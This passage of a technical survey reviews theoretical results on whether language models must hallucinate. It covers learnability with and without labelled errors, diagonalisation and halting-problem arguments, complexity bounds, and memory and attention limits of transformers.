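This example uses round numbers but the same reasoning as their proof. Suppose two topics each have a trillion plausible statements. All of them are true on the first topic, but only a random million are true on the second. The learner must choose between two models, one for each topic. The model that generates statements about the first topic never errs, and the one that generates statements about the second nearly always does. Half of the training data come from each topic, with all true statements on a topic equally likely. A learner with 500 examples has a 97% chance of seeing no statement twice. Without repeats, the data don't reveal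 which topic has fewer true statements, so the learner can only guess which model to choose.

A larger corpus would contain repeats, which would reveal which topic is sparse. But no amount of data is enough in every case, because for a corpus of any size, the example can include enough truths on the sparse topic to make repeats unlikely.

An improper learner can avoid errors by repeating its training data. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues also require the model to be at least as informative as $p$. They allow several measures of informativeness, such as entropy or the probability a model assigns to statements outside the training data.

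An improper learner can meet both requirements if it is given in advance a collection of candidates for $V$ with a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension $d$, meaning that at most $d$ statements can be true or false in every combination. The learner keeps the candidates that contain all of its training examples. It then outputs the most informative model whose hallucination rate would be at most $\varepsilon$ under every remaining candidate.

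With enough examples, $p$ itself is very likely to be among these models, because any candidate that left out more than $\varepsilon$ of its probability would have conflicted with some example. The chosen model is then at least as informative as $p$. The number of examples needed is at most proportional to

$$\frac{d\ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The learner needs no labels because the restriction on $V$ takes their place. But it has to search all possible models, which Wu and colleagues say is not computationally efficient. They also prove that for some collections, no learner can succeed with fewer than about $d/\varepsilon$ examples.

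For the 1,000 birthdays, $d$ is 1,000, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the formula gives about 460,000 examples, ignoring a constant factor. A corpus that size would include each person hundreds of times, so the theorem doesn't help with arbitrary facts that are missing from the data.

The collection containing $\mathbb{Z}$ and all the $L_i$ has dimension only 1. A learner can avoid errors there by never going below the smallest number it has seen. This is consistent with the impossibility of breadth, because an informative model may still leave out some valid strings.

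A proper learner can fail even when $V$ is restricted. Suppose there are two candidates with 100 statements each that share exactly one statement, and two models, each uniform over one candidate. If the data contain only the shared statement, the learner can only guess between the models, and the wrong one has a hallucination rate of 99%. Wu and colleagues show that proper learning becomes possible if $p$ is informative enough to rule out such cases.

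### Detecting hallucinations in a finished model

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether an algorithm can learn to detect a language model's errors. An adversary picks an unknown language $V$ from a countable list and the set $G$ of all strings a language model can output. The algorithm sees the strings of $V$ one at a time and can ask whether a given string is in $G$. At each step it declares whether $G$ contains a string outside $V$, and it succeeds if all its declarations are correct from some step on.

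Detection is possible exactly when a learner could identify $V$ in the limit. A detector can be built from an identification algorithm. At step $t$, the detector takes the algorithm's current guess $L$ and checks the first $t$ strings in a fixed list of all strings. It reports a hallucination if any of them is in $G$ but not in $L$. Eventually $L$ equals $V$, and the search reaches an invalid string if $G$ contains one.

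To turn a detector into an identification algorithm, do the following at step $t$:

1. Take the first $t$ candidates and discard any that lack one of the examples.
2. Run the detector on each remaining candidate, as if that candidate were the model's set of outputs.
3. Guess the first candidate in which the detector finds no hallucination.

As in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, the examples eventually eliminate every candidate before $V$ that lacks a string in $V$. The other wrong candidates before $V$ contain all of $V$ plus some invalid strings. The detector eventually rejects these candidates and accepts $V$, and from then on the guess is always $V$.

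Detection is therefore impossible for $\mathbb{Z}$ and the $L_i$. If $G$ is $\mathbb{Z}$, the adversary can use the same strategy it used against identification, revealing the next negative number each time the detector reports a hallucination. $V$ turns out to be $\mathbb{Z}$, so all the reports were false.

Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the $i$th language consists of the multiples of $i$, and mistakenly state that no detector exists for it. The smallest number seen eventually equals $i$, so a learner can identify the language and, by their own theorem, detect hallucinations.

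The difficulty arises only when $G$ is infinite. If $G$ is a single answer or any finite set of answers, a detector can report a hallucination until every string in $G$ has appeared among the examples. It will eventually be right, but until then it will treat every correct answer that has not yet appeared as an error.

Labelled errors make detection possible for every countable collection. The adversary now presents every string, valid or invalid, with a correct label. The detector reports a hallucination once it sees a string labelled invalid that is in $G$. It never raises a false alarm, and if $G$ contains an invalid string, the detector eventually reports it because that string must appear with its label.

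Karbasi and colleagues see this result as theoretical support for training on feedback from experts. But the detector in the proof is just a blacklist. It doesn't use the valid examples or the list of candidates, and can flag a model only for an error someone has already labelled. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs.

### Validity and breadth together

Kalavasis and colleagues show how labelled errors remove the conflict between validity and breadth. They rely on Gold's 1967 result that a learner can identify any language on a countable list if it sees every string with a correct label. The learner guesses the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong candidate differs from $V$ on at least one string, and the label on that string rules it out.

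One labelled error can rule out a candidate that is too large, which true examples can't do. If $V$ is $L_0$, an "invalid" label on −1 eliminates $\mathbb{Z}$ and every other $L_i$. Once a learner has identified $V$, it can produce every unseen string in $V$ and nothing else.

If the labelled examples are random draws, the probability that the learner hasn't yet identified $V$ falls exponentially with their number, at a rate that depends on the distribution. Only the label on −1 can show that $V$ is $L_0$ and not $L_1$, so if −1 comes up once in a billion draws, the learner may need billions of examples.

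Labels help much less with arbitrary facts, because one error doesn't rule out a whole pattern. If a learner finds out that a stranger wasn't born on 3 March, the chance of each remaining date rises from 1/365 to 1/364, and the learner has learned nothing about anyone else. These theorems also put no limit on the learner's memory, whereas Guo and Li's small networks confused some falsehoods with facts even after training on labelled examples.

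### A limited number of questions

Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, study a learner that may ask at most $f$ times whether a string is valid. They report an earlier result by Bai and colleagues that a finite number of questions doesn't make generation in the limit possible for any collection of languages where it was impossible without them. But when the list of candidate languages is finite, questions can reduce the number of examples the learner needs. For any two candidates, some string belongs to one and not the other, so asking about that string eliminates at least one.

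The savings can be large because the known bounds grow exponentially with the number of candidates. Butoi and Cotterell give bounds for partially ordered languages, which are simple languages that a machine can recognise without returning to a state it has left. For ten such languages over two symbols, each with a three-state machine, about 2.1 million examples are enough. With five questions, 2,048 examples are enough.

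For other collections, questions hardly help until the last one. One such collection has ten languages over ten symbols, where the $i$th language contains every string in which each symbol other than the $i$th appears exactly once. All ten languages contain the 3,628,800 strings that use each symbol once, and no two share any other string. In the worst case, eight questions eliminate only eight languages, and the learner could then see all 3,628,800 shared strings without being certain that any new string is valid. A ninth question would leave only one language, and the learner would need no examples.

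Butoi and Cotterell also allow up to $k$ unlabeled false strings among the examples. This raises their bounds by at most $k$ times the number of candidates, so with 100 false strings and ten candidates, the bounds would rise by at most 1,000 examples. For context-free languages, no algorithm can calculate how many examples are enough, whether or not the learner can ask questions.

In the basic game, a learner never knows whether it has made its last error. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) calls generation certifiable if the learner can eventually establish that everything it could output at that point is valid. It shows that asking questions about individual strings lets a learner settle on a fixed set of valid outputs in cases where examples alone don't, but the learner still can't always certify that set.

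The arithmetic progressions with finitely many extra integers show why. After any finite number of examples and answers, every number known to be valid could be an extra, and the progression could consist of numbers the learner hasn't asked about. So no infinite set of outputs is certain to be valid.

### Who can supply the labels?

The table shows what each positive result requires. None of the theorems includes a cost for labels, though some count the queries.

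| Source | What the learner gets besides true examples | Must it be correct? | What must it cover? | How much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanneke and colleagues | answers to its queries | yes | any statement it asks about | a polynomial number |
| Wu and colleagues | a restricted collection of candidates for $V$ | yes, it must include $V$ | all possible truths | no labels |
| Karbasi and colleagues | labelled errors | yes | every invalid string, eventually | no limit |
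| Kalavasis and colleagues | labelled errors, drawn at random | yes | every invalid string, with positive probability | depends on the distribution |
| Butoi and Cotterell | answers to its queries | yes | any string it asks about | at most $f$ |

A single wrong label can make the methods based on labelled errors fail. If a true statement is labelled false, Karbasi and colleagues' detector will permanently flag any model that can produce it as hallucinating, and Gold's learner will permanently reject $V$. Sometimes no algorithm could do better. For example, if the candidates are $\mathbb{Z}$ and the set of all integers except 5, one wrong label on 5 makes them indistinguishable.

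Karbasi and colleagues leave noisy labels as an open question, and the answer must depend on the kind of noise. If five people label each statement and each is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if all five share a misconception, the majority will be wrong too. Hanneke and colleagues' second algorithm can also work with partly valid statements, and partial validity could represent disagreement among raters.

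Human feedback is often a choice between two responses, which doesn't show whether either is true. Raters also can't tell whether a stranger's birthday is correct without looking it up, and the number of labels they can provide is tiny compared with the query counts above.

Automatic graders are cheaper than human ones. A grader that compares answers with a reference can be very accurate, but it works only for questions with recorded answers. A language model can grade anything, but it also makes errors. Karbasi and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which language models were much worse than people at spotting hallucinations and improved with human feedback.

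Software that checks the form of an output comes closer to an oracle. Hanneke and colleagues give the example of a compiler for LaTeX, a typesetting system, which can test whether a formula is well formed but not whether it is true. Butoi and Cotterell similarly point to output that must follow a fixed grammar or data format, where feedback is accurate and easy to obtain.

In mathematics, proof checkers can also test content. If $V$ is the set of correct formal proofs, a proof checker is exactly the oracle that Hanneke and colleagues assume. If $V$ is the set of true statements, the checker can confirm that a statement is true, but a rejected proof doesn't show that the statement is false. Somebody also has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original claim, because the proof checker can't.

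## Do computability and complexity theory make hallucination inevitable?

No program can determine for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists, even though a program can check any formal proof it is given. This is a result of computability theory, which studies what programs can do with unlimited time and memory. Several papers use such results to argue that language models must hallucinate. How much these results imply depends on whether the model or the truth is fixed first, and on whether the model may decline to answer.

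### A truth built to defeat a list of models

Xu and colleagues assume that every question $s$ has a single correct answer $f(s)$, that some program can compute $f$, and that a learner trains on the correct answers to the questions $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$ in order. They count the learner as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, it still gets at least one question wrong.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The table shows hypothetical answers from three models to three yes-or-no questions. The last row gives the correct answers, chosen to contradict the bold answers on the diagonal.

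| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2 and model 3 about question 3. The same construction works for an endless list of models. If $h_k(s)$ is the $k$th model's answer to question $s$, the correct answer to the $k$th question, $f(s_k)$, can be anything except $h_k(s_k)$.

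The numbering that Xu and colleagues use keeps the construction from being circular, even though the models learn from a truth that is defined by their answers. They count each stage of training as a separate model, and the version trained on $j$ examples always comes later than position $j$ on the list, so the correct answers to its training questions are fixed before its own answer is used. For a single learner, this amounts to showing it the first $j$ correct answers, having it answer the next question, and then defining the truth as something else.

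They prove three main theorems:

1. For every list of models that a program can generate, there is a computable $f$ for which every model on the list, at every stage of training, gets at least one question wrong.
2. For every such list, there is also a computable $f$ for which each of them gets infinitely many questions wrong.
3. For every single computable model, there is a computable $f$ with the same effect.

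For the second theorem, they choose $f(s_k)$ to differ from the answers of all the first $k$ models. This doesn't work if the only possible answers are yes and no, but one can instead contradict one model at a time, in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which picks each model infinitely many times. Mohsin and colleagues attempt a proof along these lines, but their formula for picking the model, $k \bmod (k+1)$, always equals $k$, so each model is picked only once. The third theorem follows from the other two, because a single model is a list of length one.

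### Which comes first, the model or the truth?

All three theorems fix the models before choosing the truth, so they don't show that a given truth makes every model err. A fourth model that answers no, no, yes would get everything in the table right, and making it err would take a fourth question. In general, if $f$ is computable, a program that computes $f$ never errs.

This is consistent with the first theorem because no program can list all computable models. If one could, the diagonal truth $f$ would be computable and so would be on the list, which means it would have to differ from itself on some question.

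A program can, however, list all the models that run in polynomial time, which means in at most some fixed power of the length of the question. Xu and colleagues place all existing language models in this group, so there is one computable truth that they all get wrong. But this truth is an artificial function that no polynomial-time program can compute, unlike a list of birthdays.

The most concrete example is ranking, such as putting films in order. For every learner, there is a computable ranking whose next pair the learner always misjudges after training on the earlier comparisons. The ranking is built pair by pair to contradict that one learner. If each pair were ordered at random, the same learner would be right about half the time.

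Suzuki and colleagues reverse the order of the quantifiers and prove that there is a single truth about which every computable model is wrong infinitely often. That truth must be one that no program can compute.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is a natural example of such a truth. The problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If some program $H$ could, one could write another program $D$ that runs $H$ to predict $D$'s own behaviour and then does the opposite. $D$ would stop if $H$ predicted that it would run forever, and vice versa, so $H$ would be wrong about $D$.

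Mohsin and colleagues use the undecidability of the halting problem to show that any computable model that always answers yes or no gets infinitely many halting questions wrong. If it made only finitely many errors, a programmer could correct them with a table, and the corrected model would solve the halting problem.

Here the correct answers are the same for every model, but which questions a model gets wrong depends on the model. For any particular program, either "it stops" or "it runs forever" is correct, and a model with that answer built in gets it right. So the theorem doesn't identify any question that all models must get wrong.

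*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) draws the much broader conclusion that every stage, from compiling the training data to generating text, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations. Its argument relies on the halting problem and on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent, computable set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), part of that argument reduces the detection of a model's own hallucinations to the halting problem.

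Undecidability alone does not make hallucination inevitable. If a problem is undecidable, no single program solves every case, but a system may never face the hard cases or may abstain on them. For example, Kalai and colleagues describe a database with a calculator that never errs. Being unable to detect every possible error also does not cause a model to make one.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) makes a similar argument, partly on the grounds that a language model can't predict how many tokens it will generate. But models in use have a maximum output length, so one can find the number of tokens by running them. A model can also give a true reply without being able to predict the reply's length.

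As for Gödel's theorem, Suzuki and colleagues point out that a model can give an acceptable answer about an undecidable statement. For example, the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of set theory, and a model can reply with that fact.

### Infinitely many errors, negligible probability

Suzuki and colleagues' main theorem concerns how often a user would encounter an error. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of users' questions, and let $F(s)$ be the set of acceptable answers to question $s$. The training data consist of $m$ questions drawn independently from $\mu$, each with an acceptable answer. There is a learner such that for every $\mu$, every error rate $\varepsilon > 0$ and every failure probability $\delta > 0$, some number of examples $\bar m$ is enough. Whatever the acceptable answers are, if $m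 \ge \bar m$ then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the trained model $h$ satisfies

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mu}[h(s) \notin F(s)] < \varepsilon$$

The theorem assumes that every question has an acceptable answer, that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training data, and that all the training answers are acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues say the last assumption could be relaxed so that only the most frequent answer to each question has to be acceptable.

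The theorem doesn't require the truth to be computable, so it even covers the halting problem. But someone would then have to supply the correct answers to the halting questions in the training data.

The required number of examples can depend on $\mu$. To fix it in advance, a developer has to know something about how long users' questions are. Without that knowledge, for any learner and any $m$, the expected error rate is at least 1/2 for some truth and some distribution. For instance, users might ask more than $2m$ different questions equally often, so the $m$ examples would cover fewer than half of them.

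Even with that knowledge, the number of examples required is enormous. If questions use an alphabet of 27 characters and only 0.4% of questions are longer than 20 characters, the formula gives about $2 \times 10^{34}$ examples for $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$. Suzuki and colleagues prove that exponential growth is unavoidable without assumptions about the structure of language. Real models can exploit that structure.

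The theorem is consistent with Xu and colleagues' second theorem, in which the $k$th model on the list errs on every question from $s_k$ onward. As a learner trains, its versions appear further down the list. After 1,000 examples, even the first learner's version is beyond position 500,000. If the questions again have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the errors guaranteed by Xu and colleagues' theorem have a total probability below $2^{-500,000}$. The learner may also make many errors that their theorem doesn't guarantee.

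Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects to the assumption that there are infinitely many questions. Inputs and outputs have limited length in practice, so there are only finitely many, and a large enough training set could in theory contain them all. This rules out infinitely many errors, but building such a training set is impractical because there are about $10^{143}$ strings of 100 characters from a 27-character alphabet.

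Bowen Xu still considers hallucination inevitable, for a different reason. No finite experience guarantees that the patterns in it will continue, so a system that generalises to new situations can always be wrong. He adds that a separate detector would have the same problem, because it must also generalise. His argument is a version of the philosophical problem of induction and gives no error rate.

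### Error or silence

Xu and colleagues allow a model to decline any number of questions, but if it answers one outside its training data, they can use the diagonal argument to choose a truth that makes that answer wrong. The truth is again chosen after the model, whereas Imamura fixes the truth and asks how many questions a model can answer without ever being wrong.

For some questions, the model must sometimes abstain even though a definite answer exists. Consider questions of the form "Does this program output yes or no when given its own text?" Some programs output yes, some output no, and some never output anything. Suppose a computable model always replies with yes, no or "I don't know". One can then write a program $D$ as follows:

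1. $D$ takes the text of any program and asks the model what that program outputs when given its own text.
2. If the model answers yes, $D$ outputs no.
3. If the model answers no or abstains, $D$ outputs yes.

Now suppose $D$ receives its own text as input. If the model answers yes, $D$ outputs no, so the model is wrong. If the model answers no, $D$ outputs yes, so the model is wrong again. If the model abstains, it makes no error, but the correct answer is yes, which anyone could find out by running $D$.

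Two sets are computably inseparable if no program that always stops can answer yes on everything in the first set and no on everything in the second, however it responds to everything else. For example, the programs that output yes and those that output no are computably inseparable. Imamura's theorem is that a computable model that never errs can't answer every question in two such sets.

His example is mathematical proof. For any consistent, computable set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, the provable statements and the refutable ones are computably inseparable. A model that always replies and never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that the axioms prove or refute. There must be infinitely many of these, since a lookup table could supply any finite number of missing answers.

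A program could search all possible proofs until it found a proof or a refutation. It would never be wrong, and it would eventually answer every question the axioms settle, but it would run forever on the rest. With a time limit, it would abstain instead, and a longer limit would let it answer more questions. Imamura shows that for some harder families of questions, even a program allowed to run forever can't cover both sets.

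For some mathematical theories, an algorithm can answer every question correctly. These include Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, and the elementary theory of the real numbers. In these areas computability theory doesn't force a model to err or abstain, although Imamura notes that this doesn't show that a deployed model will answer correctly.

### What an outside oracle changes

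*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* represents retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, as an oracle that is always right, even where no program could be. Its theorem is that for some set of correct answers, every ordinary model hallucinates but a model with an oracle doesn't.

The second half holds by definition, because the proof defines the truth as whatever the oracle returns and the model copies it. The first half has a gap, because the proof builds a different oracle to contradict each model, while the theorem needs a single oracle that contradicts them all. A correct halting oracle is one example, since a model with access to it gets every halting question right, which no ordinary program can do.

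A real document collection is a finite amount of data with a search program, not an oracle in this sense, so a model that uses it is still computable. If the collection is fixed first, the diagonal argument gives a ground truth that the combined system gets wrong. Xu and colleagues nevertheless say that their third theorem doesn't apply to models with outside knowledge, because such a model gets information about $f$ from a source other than its training examples. This is reasonable if somebody compiled the collection by checking the facts. Once the 368 missing birthdays are in a register, a model that consults it can answer correctly, and nobody can change the dates to make it wrong.

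Even a perfect halting oracle would leave some questions unanswerable, because it can't solve the halting problem for programs that use it. A stronger oracle could solve that problem, but not the halting problem for programs that use the stronger oracle, and so on. Imamura proves his theorem at every level of this hierarchy.

### Questions that take too long

Some questions have computable answers that take too long to compute, and complexity theory studies limits of this kind. For example, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for deciding whether statements in Presburger arithmetic are true needs at least about $2^{2^{cn}}$ steps in the worst case for statements of length $n$.

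In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues consider the question "What is the decryption of $c$?", where $c$ is an encrypted message and "I don't know" is a valid response. Correct examples are easy to produce, because whoever encrypts a message knows what it says. But if the cipher is secure, no efficient program without the key can tell the right message from a random one much better than chance.

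This greatly affects their bound with prompts. Suppose the messages are random 128-bit strings and the training data always give the right one. An efficient language model yields an efficient classifier, which must then misclassify about half the time. Each prompt has two valid responses and about $3 \times 10^{38}$ errors, so the hallucination rate is at least about $1 - \gamma$. An efficient calibrated model would almost always invent a message. A model could still avoid error by always abstaining.

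Sikka and Sikka (2025) make a more general argument in *Hallucination Stations*, based on the running time of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They estimate that a transformer takes about $N^2 d$ steps to process $N$ tokens, each represented by $d$ numbers. The number of steps doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. On their system, a Llama model with three billion parameters always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on an input of 17 tokens. They conclude that a model must hallucinate if the prompt contains a task that takes on the order of $n^3$ steps or more, where $n$ is smaller than $N$.

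Several of their examples don't support this:

- **Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices** takes about $n^3$ steps by the ordinary method. But writing the matrices in the prompt takes at least $2n^2$ tokens, so $N^2$ is at least $4n^4$, which is more than enough.
- **Listing all strings of length $k$** takes exponential time, but the list is exponentially long too, and the model runs its network again for every token it writes. Sikka and Sikka also say that a model can't count these strings. For two symbols the count is $2^k$, which takes only $k$ doublings.
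- **Checking that a route is the shortest** through 20 cities means comparing about $6 \times 10^{16}$ routes if one tries them all. A standard method called dynamic programming needs only about 400 million steps, fewer than the Llama model performs on 17 tokens. The network may still be unable to carry out that method.

The formal proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Roughly, for any time limit, some yes-or-no problems can't be solved within the limit but can be solved with sufficiently more time. So there are problems that a model with a fixed time limit can't solve in every case, but the theorem doesn't show that route planning or any other particular task is one of them.

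Sikka and Sikka also define hallucination more broadly than most authors do, counting even a correct answer if it was reached by luck. Under the usual definition, a model that lacks the time to solve a problem can avoid hallucinating by replying that it can't solve it.

### Reasoning steps and tools

Sikka and Sikka doubt that the intermediate steps of reasoning models remove the limit, because each step is still a run of the same network. This reason isn't convincing, since a computer's processor also does very little in each step but can carry out long calculations by taking many of them. Separate limits apply to what a single transformer layer can compute, but the running-time argument depends on the total number of steps.

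Their other, better reason is that the number of reasoning tokens is limited, and some tasks need far more steps than there are tokens. They cite experiments by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed at the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, once it became complex enough. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and more than a million for twenty.

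A model that can run code can use a short program to generate a million moves instead of writing them out itself. The limit then depends on the computer that runs the program. This limit is much higher, but a task of $2^{60}$ steps would still take 36 years at a billion steps a second. Tools don't help with the halting problem, because a model with a code interpreter is still a program. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together, or a model combined with more rigorous software, can do more than one model alone.

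They also argue that a second model can't check the first one's work, since checking can be as hard as the task itself. This is true of some tasks, but many others are much easier to check than to solve. It may be hard to find numbers in a given list that add up to a given total, but anyone can check a proposed set by adding. A model can therefore make its answer easier to check by supplying the set of numbers or a formal proof.

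### Which results depend on a conjecture?

The computability results are unconditional, but many results about running time depend on unproved assumptions. The best known is P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check can't be solved in polynomial time. Xu and colleagues assume it for three of the problems they list as prone to hallucination. One is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables.

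| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| For every list of models, some computable truth defeats them all | nothing unproved |
| No program solves the halting problem | nothing unproved |
| A model that never errs must abstain on some provable or refutable statements | nothing unproved |
| Polynomial-time models can't list all $2^n$ strings or decide Presburger arithmetic | nothing unproved |
| Some problems need more time than a given limit | nothing unproved |
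| Polynomial-time models can't always solve SAT, subset sum or entailment in propositional logic | P ≠ NP |
| Efficient models can't decrypt messages without the key | the cipher is secure, which requires at least P ≠ NP |
| 3-SAT takes exponential time | the Exponential Time Hypothesis, now refuted |
| Self-attention takes quadratic time | the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, now refuted |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which the formula consists of clauses with three variables each. It stated that for some $c > 0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for formulas with $n$ variables. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that disproves it. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), for $m$ clauses of any fixed size the algorithm takes

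$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, which also refutes the strong version of the hypothesis. Researchers had used the two hypotheses to show that many other problems are hard, such as finding large groups of mutually connected points in a network, and those results have lost their support. But the new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so P ≠ NP remains open and the results that assume it are unaffected.

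One result that lost its support concerns transformers. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved that self-attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, needs quadratic time unless the strong hypothesis is false. Sikka and Sikka cite this paper for their estimate of $N^2 d$ steps. But their argument needs only an upper limit on how much work a standard transformer does, so it doesn't depend on whether a faster method exists.

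The refutation also makes no practical difference to a model given a hard formula. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

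## What do the architecture and the training method add?

Almost all current language models are transformers trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in a direction that lowers the loss. Results from computability theory hold for any program, so they don't depend on the architecture or training method. Theorems that take these into account can explain more specific kinds of error, but most cover networks far smaller and simpler than the ones in use.

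### Finding a grandfather in a single layer

Suppose a prompt lists the fathers of $n$ children, then the fathers of $n$ men, and asks for one child's grandfather. This is an example of function composition. If $g$ gives each child's father and $f$ gives each man's father, the answer for child $x$ is $f(g(x))$. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single transformer layer can't answer such questions reliably when the lists are long enough.

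A transformer layer moves information between tokens through attention heads. For the token at position $t$, each head computes a weighted average over all the tokens:

$$y_t = \frac{\sum_j r_{t,j}\,v_j}{\sum_j r_{t,j}}$$

Here $v_j$ is a list of $d$ numbers that depends only on token $j$, and the weight $r_{t,j}$ depends only on tokens $t$ and $j$. The layer has $H$ heads, stores each number with $p$ bits, and combines the heads' results into its output. The answer must appear at the position of the child's name in the question.

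The proof uses three imaginary people who share the problem. Grace has the list for $g$, Faye has the list for $f$, and all three know which child the question is about. Xavier has to answer it using only one message each from Grace and Faye, who can't talk to each other.

1. Grace can simply send the name of the child's father.
2. Faye doesn't know who the father is, so her message has to cover every man on her list. There are $n^n$ possible lists, and it takes $n\log_2 n$ bits to specify one of them.
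3. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two different lists lead to the same message. They disagree about some man, and if he is the child's father, Xavier can't tell which answer is right.
4. A transformer layer would give them a way to solve the problem. Each sum in the formula splits into a part from Faye's tokens, a part from Grace's and a part from the question. For each head, Faye only has to send her part of the numerator ($d$ numbers) and her part of the denominator (one number), which makes $H(d+1)p$ bits in total.

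A layer with $H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n$ must therefore get some questions wrong. Its error rate over random lists and questions is at least $R/(3n\log_2 n)$, where $R = n\log_2 n - H(d+1)p$.

For 12 heads with $d = 64$ and 16 bits per number, Faye's message has 12,480 bits, so the theorem applies to lists of more than about 1,200 names. With 2,000 names, the layer errs at least 14% of the time. For a layer with 96 heads and $d = 128$, the theorem applies only to lists of more than about 14,000 names. The lower bound on the error rate never exceeds one third, however long the list.

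Composition matters less to the argument than one might expect, because Grace's message isn't counted in the communication limit. Peng and colleagues point out that the argument also covers a single lookup, such as "where was Einstein born?" after a list of birthplaces, if the answer must appear at the last token. In a single layer, the last token's attention weights can't use the name to pick out the right birthplace, because no information has yet moved from the name to the last token.

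### More layers and written reasoning

A second layer removes this obstacle. The first layer can copy the father's name to the child's position, and the second can use it to find the grandfather. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound no longer holds for multiple layers, and language models in use have dozens of them. Like the trigram example, the theorem shows that one family of models is too weak for a task that a richer family can do. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proposes a different attention mechanism that avoids such limits.

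Written reasoning also helps, because a model that first writes down the father's name has only one lookup left. For a single layer that applies a function many times in a row, Peng and colleagues prove that the number of reasoning steps must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$. But the chain of functions in their proof has length $\frac{1}{100}\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$, which for the 12-head layer reaches 2 only when the list has about 490 million names.

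Another result applies to transformers with any fixed number of layers. A program can compute such a transformer's output for a prompt of $N$ tokens with memory proportional to $\log N$, because it can recompute intermediate values instead of storing them. The conjecture L ≠ NL, which is widely believed but unproved, implies that this much memory isn't enough to decide whether a conclusion follows from given premises through a chain of one-step derivations. If the conjecture holds, a transformer that answers immediately must fail on some long enough prompts, though nobody knows how long those prompts must be. The result doesn't cover a model that writes out its reasoning, because the model can use the text as extra memory.

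These theorems are all about failing to find the right answer, but a layer that can't identify the grandfather could still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

### Facts stored in a matrix

In the grandfather problem the facts are in the prompt. A model that answers from memory has to keep them in its weights, and Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, describe a simple way to do this. They represent each input $x$, such as a person, by a random list $e_x$ of $d$ numbers, and each answer $y$ by another random list $u_y$, all scaled to length 1. To store the facts, they add up one matrix for each:

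$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,e_x^{\top}$$

Multiplying this matrix by a person's list retrieves the answer, plus some noise from the other facts:

$$W e_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} (e_{x'} \cdot e_x)\,u_{f(x')}$$

Random lists in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each product $e_{x'} \cdot e_x$ is close to zero. The model gives the answer whose list best matches the result. With $d = 1{,}000$ and 10,000 facts, the right answer scores about 1, and wrong answers mostly score between −0.2 and 0.2. The noise in these scores is proportional to $\sqrt{N}/d$ for $N$ facts, so the matrix can hold a number of facts roughly proportional to $d^2$, the number of its entries.

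Nichani and colleagues prove this up to logarithmic factors, on the condition that no two inputs share an answer. Birthdays break this condition because two people can share one, but a two-layer network doesn't need it. They also prove that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact perfectly if the number of parameters in either its attention heads or its feed-forward part grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. In their experiments, the number of facts that trained networks could store grew linearly with network size. Because of the logarithmic factors, the theorem doesn't give a capacity in bits per parameter.

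Their lower bound applies when a model doesn't have enough memory to store every fact. If each of $N$ inputs has one of $M$ equally likely answers, a model with $B$ bits can store about $B/\log_2 M$ facts. Even if it stores the most common ones, its loss is at least $\log M$ times the total frequency of the rest. If the $i$th most common fact has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{1.5}$, quadrupling the memory only halves this minimum loss.

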